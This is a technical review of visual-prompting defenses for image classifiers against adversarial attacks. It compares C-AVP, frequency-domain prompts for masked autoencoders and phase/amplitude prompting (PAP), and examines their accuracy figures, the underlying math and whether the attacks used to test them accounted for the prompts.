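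Under the rule they prefer, the classifier first labels the picture without a prompt, then runs again with the prompt for that label to give the final answer. This is faster because it takes two runs instead of one per class. On a clean CIFAR-10 picture, the initial label is right about 95 percent of the time, so the picture usually gets the prompt for its true class, which explains the clean accuracy of 92.67 percent.

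On an attacked picture, the same rule helps the attacker. Xu and colleagues' AutoAttack figures appear to come from attacks on the bare model, which made it mislabel every test picture. The initial label is then always wrong, so the defense adds the prompt for the wrong label. For example, an attacked dog picture that the classifier labels "cat" gets the cat prompt. The trigger loss is supposed to stop that prompt from favoring "cat" on dog pictures, but as written it covers only clean ones, and the classifier already labels this one "cat". The second run therefore nearly always gives a wrong label again.

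Trying every prompt avoids this problem because the bare model's mistaken label does not affect the choice. The attacked dog picture is still tested with the dog prompt. The perturbation was not designed for the prompted picture, so it may do less harm there. If the confidence in "dog" recovers enough, the rule returns the right label. But every clean picture is also tested with nine mismatched prompts, and any of them can produce a higher confidence than the correct prompt. In Xu and colleagues' runs, this lowered clean accuracy from 92.67 to 52.17 percent.

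Neither rule gives both high clean accuracy and substantial robustness. The 92.67 percent clean accuracy and the 32.26 percent robust accuracy come from different rules, so they shouldn't be quoted together as the results of one defense. The 0.61 percent is also an unfair summary of C-AVP, because C-AVP's selection loss trains the prompts for the rule that tries them all.

The rule affects accuracy under other attacks in the same way. Against the Carlini-Wagner and DDN attacks, which had no stated budget, C-AVP scored 1.93 and 1.05 percent when it followed the predicted label, and 46.78 and 39.51 percent when it tried every prompt. The higher Carlini-Wagner score is only about five points below C-AVP's clean accuracy, which is consistent with how easily a small change undoes a minimum-norm attack.

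Xu and colleagues also tested Gaussian blur, which smooths a picture and requires no learning. Blurring every picture before the bare ResNet18 classified it gave 70.57 percent clean accuracy and 25.92 percent under AutoAttack at 8/255. C-AVP with its original rule has about six points more robust accuracy than blurring but 18 points less clean accuracy. If the AutoAttack pictures were again computed on the bare model, a good part of C-AVP's measured robustness may reflect how fragile such pictures are. In a separate test where the attacker targeted the prompts, Xu and colleagues measured 0.01 percent robust accuracy for C-AVP.

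C-AVP with the predicted-label rule made almost no difference on models that were already adversarially trained. Across three variants of adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 to 0.9 points and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

The learned patterns also depend heavily on the network they were trained for. Xu and colleagues added the normally trained ResNet18's CIFAR-10 prompts to the inputs of other normally trained networks. Clean accuracy fell from 93.13 to 21.60 percent on VGG19, an older convolutional network, and from 95.42 to 10.24 percent on a wider relative of ResNet18. The last figure is about what a classifier would score by giving every picture the same label. If the patterns helped recognition by emphasizing real features of dogs or trucks, they should have carried over better.

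### Results on larger models

Huang and colleagues tested C-AVP on a model pretrained on ImageNet to reconstruct hidden image patches, then trained as a classifier. Without a defense, its accuracy was 83.6 percent on clean images and 1.9 percent under PGD at 1/255. C-AVP lowered clean accuracy to 50.2 percent and raised robust accuracy to 31.3 percent. This robust accuracy is similar to the CIFAR-10 results, but the attack was allowed only an eighth of the perturbation size.

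The experiments probably tried every class's prompt on each picture. The clean accuracy of 50.2 percent is typical of that method. Combining C-AVP with AutoAttack ran out of memory on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but ran on a set of 47 textures and a set of 200 kinds of birds. This is consistent with code that adds every prompt to every picture, because its memory use would grow with the number of classes.

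The texture results cast doubt on the PGD figures. With C-AVP, the model classified 46.0 percent of the clean textures correctly, but 55.1 percent of those attacked with PGD at 4/255. A working attack on the full system could not raise accuracy, because it could always leave the picture unchanged. Either the attack left out the prompts or its gradients were misleading. PGD was a weak test even of the bare model, which kept 39.4 percent accuracy under PGD but only 5.2 percent under AutoAttack at the same budget. C-AVP raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 25.4 percent, so the prompts did help, but this is far below the 55.1 percent measured with PGD. Because of the memory failure on ImageNet, there is no AutoAttack figure to check the 31.3 percent against.

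Jia and colleagues' averages are low for a different reason. They trained with 16 pictures per class, and on three of the 11 datasets (food, aircraft and human actions), clean accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.33 percent. Each of these datasets has about 100 classes, so the results are close to random guessing. Without these three datasets, average clean accuracy would rise from 33.59 to 45.8 percent and average robust accuracy from 14.28 to 19.3 percent.

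These prompts were probably universal, like the visual prompt in Li and colleagues' experiments, rather than class-wise. Jia and colleagues also trained C-AVP on ImageNet and applied it to the other ten datasets, where it classified 56.53 percent of the clean food pictures correctly. Class-wise ImageNet prompts could hardly do that, since the selection rule can only return labels that have a prompt.

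## What changes when the prompt is added to an image's frequencies?

A prompt added to an image's frequencies can change fine detail without changing the broad shapes. Huang and colleagues built a defense for masked autoencoders on this idea. On ImageNet, at an L∞ budget of 1/255, their prompts raised accuracy under PGD from 1.9 to 69.3 percent while lowering clean accuracy by less than one point. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, accuracy reached only 15.9 percent. Most of the gain seems to depend on which frequencies the prompt may change and on having many prompts to choose from, since moving from pixels to frequencies adds little by itself.

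### Low and high frequencies

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. It is the sum of an average and two waves:

| Pattern | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow wave | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Fast wave | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

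A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes across the row, which is one for the slow wave and two for the fast wave. In a photograph, low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field. High frequencies carry fur, grain and the sharpness of edges.

For an image with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the transform computes one number for each pair of frequencies, $u$ cycles vertically and $v$ cycles horizontally:

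$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{H-1}\sum_{n=0}^{W-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i\,(um/H + vn/W)}.$$

Each $F(u,v)$ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the wave's amplitude and whose angle gives its phase. Together, these numbers make up the image's spectrum, and the inverse transform recovers the image from it exactly. Researchers usually draw the spectrum with the lowest frequencies in the center.

A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and deletes the rest. In the example, deleting the fast wave leaves 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5. If an attacker had added 0.03, −0.03, 0.03 and −0.03 to the pixels, the filter would have deleted that change too, because the change affected only the fast wave. If the attacker had instead brightened all four pixels by 0.03, the filter would have left that change in place.

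A prompt adds to the spectrum and deletes nothing. Raising the fast wave from 0.1 to 0.3 has the same effect as adding 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2 to the pixels. This holds in general because the transform is linear. With a prompt $p$ and a mask $m$ that limits it to certain frequencies,

$$\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(x) + m\cdot p\big) = x + \mathcal{F}^{-1}(m\cdot p).$$

Adding a fixed prompt to an image's frequencies is therefore equivalent to adding a fixed prompt to its pixels, and it leaves the attacker's perturbation δ unchanged. This does not hold for prompts that alter amplitude and phase separately. Any difference from a pixel prompt must come from limiting the prompt to certain frequencies, from how it is trained, or from the rule for choosing among several prompts.

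### The weakness of masked autoencoders

The ImageNet test of C-AVP used a masked autoencoder (MAE), a vision transformer that first learns to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches without labels, then learns to classify from labeled images. Huang and colleagues compared an MAE with four transformers of the same size whose pretraining differed. One learned from labels throughout. MoCo v3 used contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. BEiT and PeCo predicted a code from a fixed codebook for each hidden patch instead of its pixels. All figures are percentages on ImageNet, and PGD took 20 steps.

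| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 11.9 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 13.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The MAE is clearly the weakest of the five models under PGD, with 1.9 percent accuracy at 1/255 against 8.8 percent for the supervised model. But none of the five is usefully robust, since AutoAttack at 1/255 reduces them all to 0.4 percent or less. The gap between the MAE and the supervised model also depends on the attack. Huang and colleagues measured 5.9 percent for the MAE and 13.7 percent for the supervised model under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.2, but 58.4 and 58.7 percent in their mildest L2 test with PGD.

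Their explanation is based on the reconstruction target. Raw pixels include texture and noise as well as the objects in a scene, so a model that reconstructs them must use capacity for fine detail. A codebook entry describes more of what a patch depicts and less of its exact appearance. If this is right, the MAE should depend more on medium and high frequencies than the other models do.

Two measurements are consistent with that. Huang and colleagues passed clean ImageNet images through low-pass filters that kept only the center of the spectrum, with radii from 10 to 30, and the MAE classified the filtered images less accurately than the other four models. They also applied the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, to each image and computed how strongly the loss responds to each frequency. The MAE's loss responded relatively more strongly to medium and high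 frequencies.

The filtering test used no attacks, so it shows which frequencies the MAE needs for recognition but gives only indirect evidence of where it is vulnerable. In a third experiment, which bears more directly on the cause, Huang and colleagues pretrained the MAE with an additional loss that compares the features of the original and reconstructed images in a small pretrained transformer. Accuracy rose from 1.9 to 9.3 percent under PGD at 1/255 and from 0 to 2.3 percent under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy rose slightly to 83.9 percent. The reconstruction target therefore affects robustness, although this experiment alone cannot show that frequencies are the reason.

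### From an image to its prompted version

The defense needs a set of prompts and a way to choose among them without knowing an image's label. Huang and colleagues ran the MAE's training images through its pretrained encoder and grouped the resulting features into 1,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places cluster centers and assigns each point to the nearest one. They call each center a prototype and learned one prompt per cluster. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, but the grouping uses no labels, so a cluster need not match a class. Images of two similar dog breeds may well share a cluster.

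At test time, an image goes through three steps.

1. The encoder $E$ extracts the image's features, and the defense takes the prompt whose prototype $c_k$ is nearest to them: $k = \arg\min_i \|E(x) - c_i\|_2^2$.
2. The defense computes the spectrum, adds the masked prompt and transforms the result back: $x_p = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathcal{F}(x) + m\cdot p_k)$.
3. The classifier $M$ runs on both versions, and the defense adds the raw scores: $M(x) + \lambda M(x_p)$, with λ = 1.

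The mask is zero for low frequencies within one eighth of the image size from the center of the spectrum. A wave at that radius repeats every eight pixels, so the prompt can use only shorter waves. The masked disc contains about 5 percent of all frequencies, but in a typical photograph they carry most of the brightness and shape.

The defense chooses a prompt based on the image's features, so it doesn't have to try every prompt as C-AVP does, or rely on the bare model's predicted label, which is nearly always wrong under attack. The perturbation also alters the image's features, so an attacked image can still end up nearest to the wrong prototype.

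The third step recovers lost clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that clean accuracy was 80.5 percent with the prompted image alone and 82.7 percent when the scores for the original image were added. The result depends on the size of the scores as well as on which label scores highest in each run. Suppose an attacked picture of a dog scores 8 for "cat" and 5 for "dog" without the prompt, and 4 and 9 with it. The sums are 12 and 14, so the answer is "dog". If the prompted scores were 5 and 7 instead, the sums would be 13 and 12, and the answer would be "cat".

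Huang and colleagues trained each prompt without any attack, adjusting it to lower the cross-entropy on prompted clean images from its cluster. An ordinary visual prompt has essentially the same objective, and Chen and colleagues got zero robust accuracy with one on CIFAR-10, though at a perturbation budget eight times as large. The objective doesn't reward robustness, so any robustness the prompts provide is a side effect of where they are placed in the spectrum and how the defense uses them.

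### Accuracy under attack

Each cell shows the accuracy in percent, first without the frequency prompts and then with them. The two smaller datasets are DTD (47 textures) and CUB200 (200 kinds of birds). Huang and colleagues also tested C-AVP on DTD.

| Target model | Data and L∞ budget | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet, 1/255 | 83.6 → 82.7 | 1.9 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 15.9 |
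| Supervised | ImageNet, 1/255 | 81.8 → 81.1 | 8.8 → 45.0 | 0.1 → 11.9 |
| BEiT | ImageNet, 1/255 | 83.2 → 83.4 | 6.9 → 30.7 | 0.0 → 5.7 |
| PeCo | ImageNet, 1/255 | 84.5 → 83.9 | 13.1 → 35.4 | 0.1 → 8.9 |
| MAE | DTD, 4/255 | 72.4 → 72.2 | 39.4 → 58.2 | 5.2 → 32.0 |
| MAE | CUB200, 4/255 | 81.8 → 81.9 | 17.8 → 62.8 | 0.2 → 23.0 |

The default attack followed gradients through the classifier but not through the choice of prompt. When Huang and colleagues made that choice differentiable, accuracy under PGD on ImageNet fell to 53.8 percent. The AutoAttack results are safer to quote because they are much lower than the PGD results.

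Frequency prompts improve on C-AVP most clearly in clean accuracy. They never lowered it by more than 0.9 points, whereas C-AVP lowered the same MAE's clean accuracy by 33 points on ImageNet. On the bird dataset, C-AVP reached 43.5 percent clean accuracy and 12.7 percent under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the frequency prompts reached 81.9 and 23.0 percent.

The MAE gains the most, and Huang and colleagues conclude that their prompts suit it best. Under PGD, it goes from last place to 24 points ahead of the supervised model, which comes second. Correcting a weakness peculiar to the MAE should only bring it roughly level with the others. A model that responds strongly to medium and high frequencies is more vulnerable to attacks in those frequencies, and prompts in them may affect it more for the same reason. Under AutoAttack, the MAE's lead over the supervised model shrinks to four points.

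Xu and colleagues found frequency prompting much less effective on other networks. With prompts, a normally trained ResNet18 reached 94.50 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 0.44 percent under AutoAttack at 8/255, in a test that appears to have been run without accounting for the prompts. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a wider convolutional network with prompts reached 2.56 percent under the same attack. The prompts raised an adversarially trained ResNet18's accuracy under AutoAttack by about 6.6 points but lowered its clean accuracy by about six points.

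These runs are not a close replication. The budget is eight times what Huang and colleagues used on ImageNet, and the networks are convolutional. Xu and colleagues also ran the same method with C-AVP's rule of trying every prompt, which suggests that they learned one prompt per class instead of one per cluster. With that rule, accuracy was 7.54 percent under AutoAttack and fell to 56.80 percent on clean images.

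The prompts appear to be mild. When Xu and colleagues moved the frequency prompts from the ResNet18 to a wider related network, its clean accuracy fell only from 95.42 to 94.53 percent, while C-AVP's prompts had reduced the same network's accuracy to chance. Huang and colleagues also observe that their prompts rarely affect how an image looks.

### Which parts of the design matter

Huang and colleagues varied the design on the MAE, again on ImageNet at 1/255 and with PGD of 20 steps. All figures are percentages.

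| Design | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 82.7 | 69.3 | 15.9 |
| Pixel prompt over the full image | 78.3 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| Frequency prompt without a mask | 80.5 | 26.6 | 3.2 |
| Low and medium frequencies only | 83.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| One universal prompt | 78.3 | 35.2 | 3.8 |
| 500 clusters | 81.3 | 68.6 | 12.2 |
| 1,500 clusters | 82.3 | 62.4 | 9.2 |
| Prompted image only, no added scores | 80.5 | 70.3 | 16.1 |

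They take the second and third rows as evidence that prompting works better on frequencies than on pixels. The difference is 16 points under PGD and about two points under AutoAttack. It can't come from frequency prompts being more expressive, because the Fourier transform is linear, so an unmasked frequency prompt can't produce any pattern that a full-size pixel prompt couldn't. If the code follows the published formula, the difference must come from training. The optimizer, AdamW, scales its steps separately for each learned number, so it takes a different path when those numbers are frequencies and can end at a different pattern.

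Removing the mask has a much larger effect, lowering accuracy from 69.3 to 26.6 percent under PGD and from 15.9 to 3.2 percent under AutoAttack. This comparison assumes that the unmasked run also used 1,000 clusters, which the ablation does not specify. The drop is surprising because an unmasked prompt could leave the low frequencies unchanged and match the default prompt exactly. Training does not reach that solution, presumably because the loss covers only clean images and so does not favor it.

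Replacing the 1,000 prompts with a universal one roughly halves accuracy under PGD, to 35.2 percent, and reduces accuracy under AutoAttack to 3.8 percent. It also lowers clean accuracy by more than four points. More clusters do not always improve accuracy. With 1,500 clusters, accuracy under AutoAttack falls to 9.2 percent, below the 12.2 percent for 500. This may be because each prompt then has fewer training images, or because a perturbation can more easily push an image from one cluster to another, but Huang and colleagues do not test either explanation. They also do not report how much the results vary over repeated runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

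Adding the scores for the unprompted image lowers accuracy under PGD by only one point, a small drop given that PGD at this budget makes the bare MAE wrong on 98 percent of images, often with high confidence. Either the prompted scores are large enough to outweigh the wrong unprompted ones, or the attack had to split its budget between the two versions of the image and so did less damage to the unprompted one.

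### Does the prompt occupy the frequencies an attacker needs?

Ordinary attacks put most of their perturbation into medium and high frequencies. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to the prompt filling those frequencies with patterns learned from the dataset, which reduces the frequencies' redundancy and narrows the space an attacker can search.

Later work mostly supports the premise about attacks. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, restricted attacks on CLIP to one frequency band at a time and measured how far the image's features moved. Small perturbations moved the features a lot at medium and high frequencies but only a little at low ones. A low-frequency attack needed a perturbation budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did at 2/255. If a prompt did block the upper frequencies, an attacker limited to 1/255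 could do little damage.

This frequency band varies with the data, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) gives spectra of PGD perturbations for a normally trained transformer, an adversarially trained transformer, and a classifier built on a diffusion model's features. On ImageNet, the normally trained transformer relied more on medium frequencies than the other two did, but it relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart did.

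An added prompt changes neither the attacker's budget nor the high-frequency pattern that the attacker adds within it, so the claim that the prompt narrows the attacker's space is harder to accept as stated. The prompt can, however, change how much the pattern matters. In the four-pixel example, the attacker raised the fast wave from 0.1 to 0.13, an increase of 30 percent. With the prompt in place, the same attack raises it from 0.3 to 0.33, an increase of 10 percent. This would disturb a network less if it reacts to relative strength, as transformers do to some degree because they rescale their features in every layer. If this explains the protection, the protection would fade as the budget grew relative to the prompt. That would fit the poor results of Xu and colleagues at 8/255, but it fits the gains on textures and birds at 4/255 less well. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues report results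 with prompts only at 1/255, so their figures can't show the trend.

The ablations support one part of the explanation, that it matters which frequencies the prompt changes. A prompt limited to low and medium frequencies leaves the MAE about as vulnerable as before. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Huang and colleagues do not report how strong the learned prompts were. A low-frequency prompt trained on clean images may have stayed close to zero because it could do little to improve classification.

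Other rows show that filling the band is not enough. The universal prompt fills the same frequencies as the 1,000 cluster prompts but gives about half their accuracy under PGD. The difference must come from the content of the prompts or the choice among them, and part of it may arise because the attack does not track that choice.

A control with random noise would help separate these possibilities. If noise of the same strength in the same frequencies protected the MAE equally well, occupying those frequencies would be enough without the learned patterns. It would also be useful to measure the spectrum of the perturbations that succeed against the defended model. If the prompt takes up the upper frequencies, successful attacks should shift toward the lower ones. Huang and colleagues report neither the noise control nor this spectrum.

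They also don't test any attack designed for the frequencies that the mask leaves untouched. *TaFD* (2026), which proposes a defense against several kinds of attack, includes one such attack, ALA, whose perturbations stay within low-frequency variations in lightness. A prompt that occupies only the upper frequencies would give no protection at lower frequencies.

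## What do separate phase and amplitude prompts add?

A phase prompt shifts the waves that make up an image, and an amplitude prompt makes them stronger or weaker. *Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting for Enhancing Adversarial Robustness* (Xu et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) combines the two in a defense called PAP. On a normally trained ResNet18, PAP raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 0 to 37.34 percent and lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. The attack appears to have been designed without taking the prompts into account. The gain came from the phase prompts alone, because training had reduced the weight of the amplitude prompts to zero.

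### Structure and texture

Picture A is the four-pixel row used earlier. It has an average of 0.5, a slow wave with amplitude 0.2 and a fast wave with amplitude 0.1. Picture B has the same average, but its slow wave has amplitude 0.1 and its fast wave 0.2. B's slow wave also peaks at the third pixel instead of the first, a phase difference of half a cycle. The last two rows of the table combine the amplitudes of one picture with the phases of the other.

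| Picture | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Amplitudes of A, phases of B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Amplitudes of B, phases of A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In both combinations, the brightest pixel is where it was in the picture that supplied the phases. The amplitudes determine how strongly the pixels around it alternate in brightness. In a photograph, phase determines where edges and outlines are, so researchers associate it with structure. They associate amplitude with texture because it determines the amount of coarse and fine variation.

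Oppenheim and Lim made the same exchange with natural images in 1981, and people recognized the result as the picture that had supplied the phases (Yıldırım, 2026, *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*).

### How much classifiers depend on phase

Classifiers may rely on different cues than people do. Yıldırım tested four classifiers on pairs of pictures from different classes, combining the magnitudes of one picture's hidden-layer values with the phases of the other's and then running the rest of the network. Most networks compute with real numbers, whose phase is just their sign.

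In late layers, the prediction followed the picture that supplied the phases or signs 91 percent of the time in a vision transformer, 88 percent in a ResNet50, and about 75 percent in two smaller networks that use Fourier transforms internally. Randomizing the phases reduced the smaller networks' score from about 78 percent to about 2 percent, while replacing each picture's magnitudes with an average over many pictures barely changed the score. The ResNet50 was an exception between blocks, where it sets negative numbers to zero and so has to carry the information in the magnitudes.

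These results support PAP less than they seem to, because the Fourier phase of the input, which a prompt changes, is different from the signs of numbers inside a network. When Yıldırım exchanged phases between raw images, the predictions of the two smaller networks followed the phases only about 14 percent of the time. Yıldırım also cites a 2021 paper by Guangyao Chen and colleagues (not the group that designed C-AVP), which found that convolutional networks rely on amplitude more than people do. PAP's main target model, ResNet18, is a convolutional network.

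In an experiment more directly relevant to the defense, Xu and colleagues replaced either the phases or the amplitudes of attacked images with those of the same images before the attack. They don't name the attack, although they trained their prompts with PGD at 8/255. The normally trained model misclassified every attacked image. It classified 47.81 percent correctly with the original phases restored and 13.41 percent with the original amplitudes restored.

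An attacker can change a wave's amplitude or its phase. The slow wave of picture A is 0.2, 0, −0.2, 0. Adding 0.03, 0, −0.03, 0 raises its amplitude to 0.23 without changing its phase, so restoring the amplitude would undo the change completely. Adding 0, 0.03, 0, −0.03 instead shifts the phase by about nine degrees and raises the amplitude only to 0.202, so restoring the phase would undo nearly all of the change.

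A small perturbation with no preferred direction would be split about equally between changes in phase and changes in amplitude. The gap between 47.81 and 13.41 percent therefore means either that the model is more sensitive to phase changes or that the attack changes phase more than amplitude. Neither repair restores accuracy to near the clean level of about 95 percent, so the attack uses both phase and amplitude.

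Other work also suggests that phase is the weak spot. Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *Phase-aware Adversarial Defense for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that ordinarily trained models are not robust to phase perturbations, so they combined adversarial training on the phase with a preprocessing step for the amplitude. Li, Li and colleagues base *DAT*, another adversarial training method, on the observation that attacks disturb phase patterns more than amplitude patterns. PAP tries to exploit the same difference without changing the model's weights.

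### What the prompts do to a picture

PAP learns one phase prompt $p_\phi$ and one amplitude prompt $p_\xi$ for each class. It splits the spectrum of a picture $x$ into phases $\phi_x$ and amplitudes $\xi_x$, adds the prompts, and transforms the result back:

$$x_p = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\phi_x + p_\phi,\;\; \xi_x + w\,p_\xi\big).$$

The amplitude prompt's weight, $w$, is the same for all classes. At test time, PAP selects prompts based on the predicted label.

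An amplitude prompt strengthens or weakens each wave without moving it, so its effect on the pixels depends on the picture. Raising the fast wave of picture A by 0.1 gives pixel values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The first pixel is still the brightest, but the row alternates more.

A phase prompt is easier to analyze. The following argument comes from the formula and is not one that Xu and colleagues make. Adding $p_\phi$ to the phases turns the angle of every number in the spectrum and leaves its magnitude alone. Writing $R$ for this operation on the picture, which is linear,

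$$R(x+\delta) = Rx + R\delta.$$

A phase prompt shifts the waves that make up the attacker's perturbation δ without changing their amplitudes, so $R\delta$ has the same L2 norm as δ. The shift rearranges the perturbation, which can spoil an attack that ignores the prompt. For example, a quarter-cycle phase prompt changes the pattern 0.03, 0, −0.03, 0 to 0, 0.03, 0, −0.03 before it reaches the classifier.

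The prompt also moves the picture's own waves. If it moved every wave by the same number of pixels, it would shift the whole picture, perturbation included, and the attack would probably still work. To disrupt an attack, the prompt has to move waves relative to one another, which also distorts the picture, so some loss of clean accuracy is to be expected.

$R$ is reversible and preserves the L2 norm, so against an L2 attacker who knows the prompt, the prompted model is exactly as robust at $x$ as the bare model is at $Rx$. For an L∞ budget this holds only approximately, because shifting the waves can change the perturbation's largest absolute value. For example, shifting the pattern 0.03, 0, −0.03, 0 by an eighth of a cycle gives roughly 0.021, 0.021, −0.021, −0.021.

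### Training the prompts

PAP initializes each class's prompts with the phases and amplitudes of one randomly chosen natural image from that class. Xu and colleagues used separate prompts for each class to capture class-specific patterns with less computation than learning a prompt for every image.

However, adding the phases of two pictures doesn't blend them. If picture B receives a phase prompt taken from itself, the two half-cycle shifts of the slow wave add up to a full cycle, and the brightest pixel moves from the third position to the first. Training therefore begins with badly scrambled pictures. The prompted examples that Xu and colleagues show look natural, so the phase shifts must become much milder during training.

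Training uses four losses. Below, $\tilde{x}$ is the attacked version of an image $x$ with true label $y$, and $h_\theta$ is the frozen target model.

- The classification loss $L_{adv}$ is the cross-entropy on the attacked picture after adding the prompts for its true class.
- The natural loss $L_{nat}$ is the same quantity for the unattacked picture.
- The reconstruction loss $L_{sim}$ compares the prompted attacked picture with the original. For each pixel, it takes $e^{|d|}$, where $d$ is the difference between the two values, and then averages over the pixels.
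- The mismatch loss $L_{mis}$ adds prompts for a randomly chosen wrong label $y'$ to the attacked picture. It is $\max\{h_\theta(\tilde{x}_{p'})_{y'} - h_\theta(\tilde{x}_{p'})_y,\, -\tau\}$, so it falls when the true label outscores the label of the prompts.

The total for normally trained models is

$$L = L_{adv} + 3\,L_{nat} + 400\,L_{sim} + 4\,L_{mis}.$$

The reconstruction loss varies very little, so its weight of 400 is less extreme than it looks. The loss equals 1 for identical pictures and rises to only 1.032 if every pixel is off by 8/255, which adds about 12.7 to the total after weighting. The term still matters a good deal, since a random guess among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. A fixed prompt can't cancel a perturbation that differs from picture to picture, so the main effect of this loss is presumably to keep the prompts mild.

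PAP weights the loss on clean images three times as heavily as the loss on attacked ones, whereas Chen and colleagues weighted the two equally in C-AVP. This difference alone should help PAP preserve more accuracy on clean images.

The mismatch loss adapts C-AVP's trigger loss to attacked images, a sensible change for a defense that relies on the predicted label. However, training draws the wrong label at random, while at test time the attack determines it. A random draw matches the attack's label one time in nine on CIFAR-10 and one time in 199 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

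### Why the amplitude prompt disappears

Xu and colleagues first tried two fixed pairs of weights on the normally trained model. With a weight of 1 for phase and 0.01 for amplitude, clean accuracy was 88.82 percent and accuracy under PGD was 34.44 percent. With the weights reversed, clean accuracy was 91.11 percent and accuracy under PGD was 5.64 percent.

PAP then sets the amplitude weight automatically. Every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), it measures accuracy on attacked training pictures with each kind of prompt on its own and updates the weight:

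$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy with amplitude prompts only}}{\text{accuracy with phase prompts only}}.$$

Training lasts 100 epochs, which allows 20 updates. On normally trained models, the final weight was 0 for both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, so the defense uses only phase on these models.

The update rule makes this outcome hard to avoid. The ratio of the two PGD figures above is 0.16. If the weight started at 1 and the ratio stayed at 0.16, the weight would be below 0.03 after two updates. As the weight shrinks, the pictures with only amplitude prompts turn back into ordinary attacked pictures, which the bare model always gets wrong. The ratio then falls to zero, and so does the weight. No later update can raise the weight from zero, because PAP only multiplies it.

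An adversarially trained model still labels many attacked images correctly without prompts, so the ratio need not collapse. On such models, the final weights were between 0.26 and 0.33. For one of them, restoring natural phases or amplitudes helped about equally, at 69.00 and 70.10 percent respectively.

A weight of zero does not prove that amplitude prompts are useless on a normal model, because the rule only compares them with phase prompts and does not test whether adding a little amplitude prompting to a phase prompt would help. Xu and colleagues' ablation of the weighting doesn't settle this either. It appears to use their adversarially trained model, since its clean accuracy with weighting, 84.34 percent on CIFAR-10, matches that model's. Removing the weighting lowered clean accuracy to 75.92 percent and average robust accuracy from 59.57 to 57.27 percent.

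### Accuracy under attack

The table gives the results, in percent, for normally trained models. Without a defense, their accuracy was at most 0.02 percent under each of the three attacks. Xu and colleagues also used WideResNet28-10, a wider residual network than ResNet18, for their transfer tests. AutoAttack had an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the other two attacks had no stated budget.

| Target model and data | Defense | Clean | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner | DDN |
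|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | None | 94.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Frequency prompts | 94.50 | 0.44 | 11.57 | 4.60 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | PAP | 87.12 | 37.34 | 80.27 | 66.22 |
| WideResNet28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | None | 66.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| WideResNet28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | Frequency prompts | 60.43 | 2.56 | 14.82 | 10.51 |
| WideResNet28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | PAP | 57.30 | 5.33 | 42.14 | 33.27 |

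On CIFAR-10, PAP performs far better than the frequency prompts of Huang and colleagues, and repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point. On Tiny-ImageNet, PAP lost about nine points of clean accuracy and gained about five points under AutoAttack. Its Tiny-ImageNet accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 42.14 percent, which makes the defense look much better than the AutoAttack result does.

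All three attacks appear to be oblivious. When Xu and colleagues retrained the prompts against an attack that used them, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 17.64 percent under 40 attack steps.

The Carlini-Wagner result is strong evidence that the main tests left the prompts out when computing the attacks. This attack, which has no limit on the size of its perturbations, reduced even an adversarially trained model without prompts to 0.84 percent accuracy. If it had successfully attacked the full system, PAP's accuracy should have fallen to a similar level. Instead, PAP kept 80.27 percent accuracy, or 92 percent of its accuracy on clean images. A minimum-norm attack that ignores the prompts would produce this result. Xu and colleagues' paper does not link to code that would show how they computed the attacks.

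### Does the right class's prompt matter?

If AutoAttack targeted the bare ResNet18, PAP's first prediction was always wrong, as C-AVP's was under the same rule. All of the 37.34 percent accuracy would then come from images given mismatched prompts, so the protection couldn't come from a pattern that makes an image look more like its true class.

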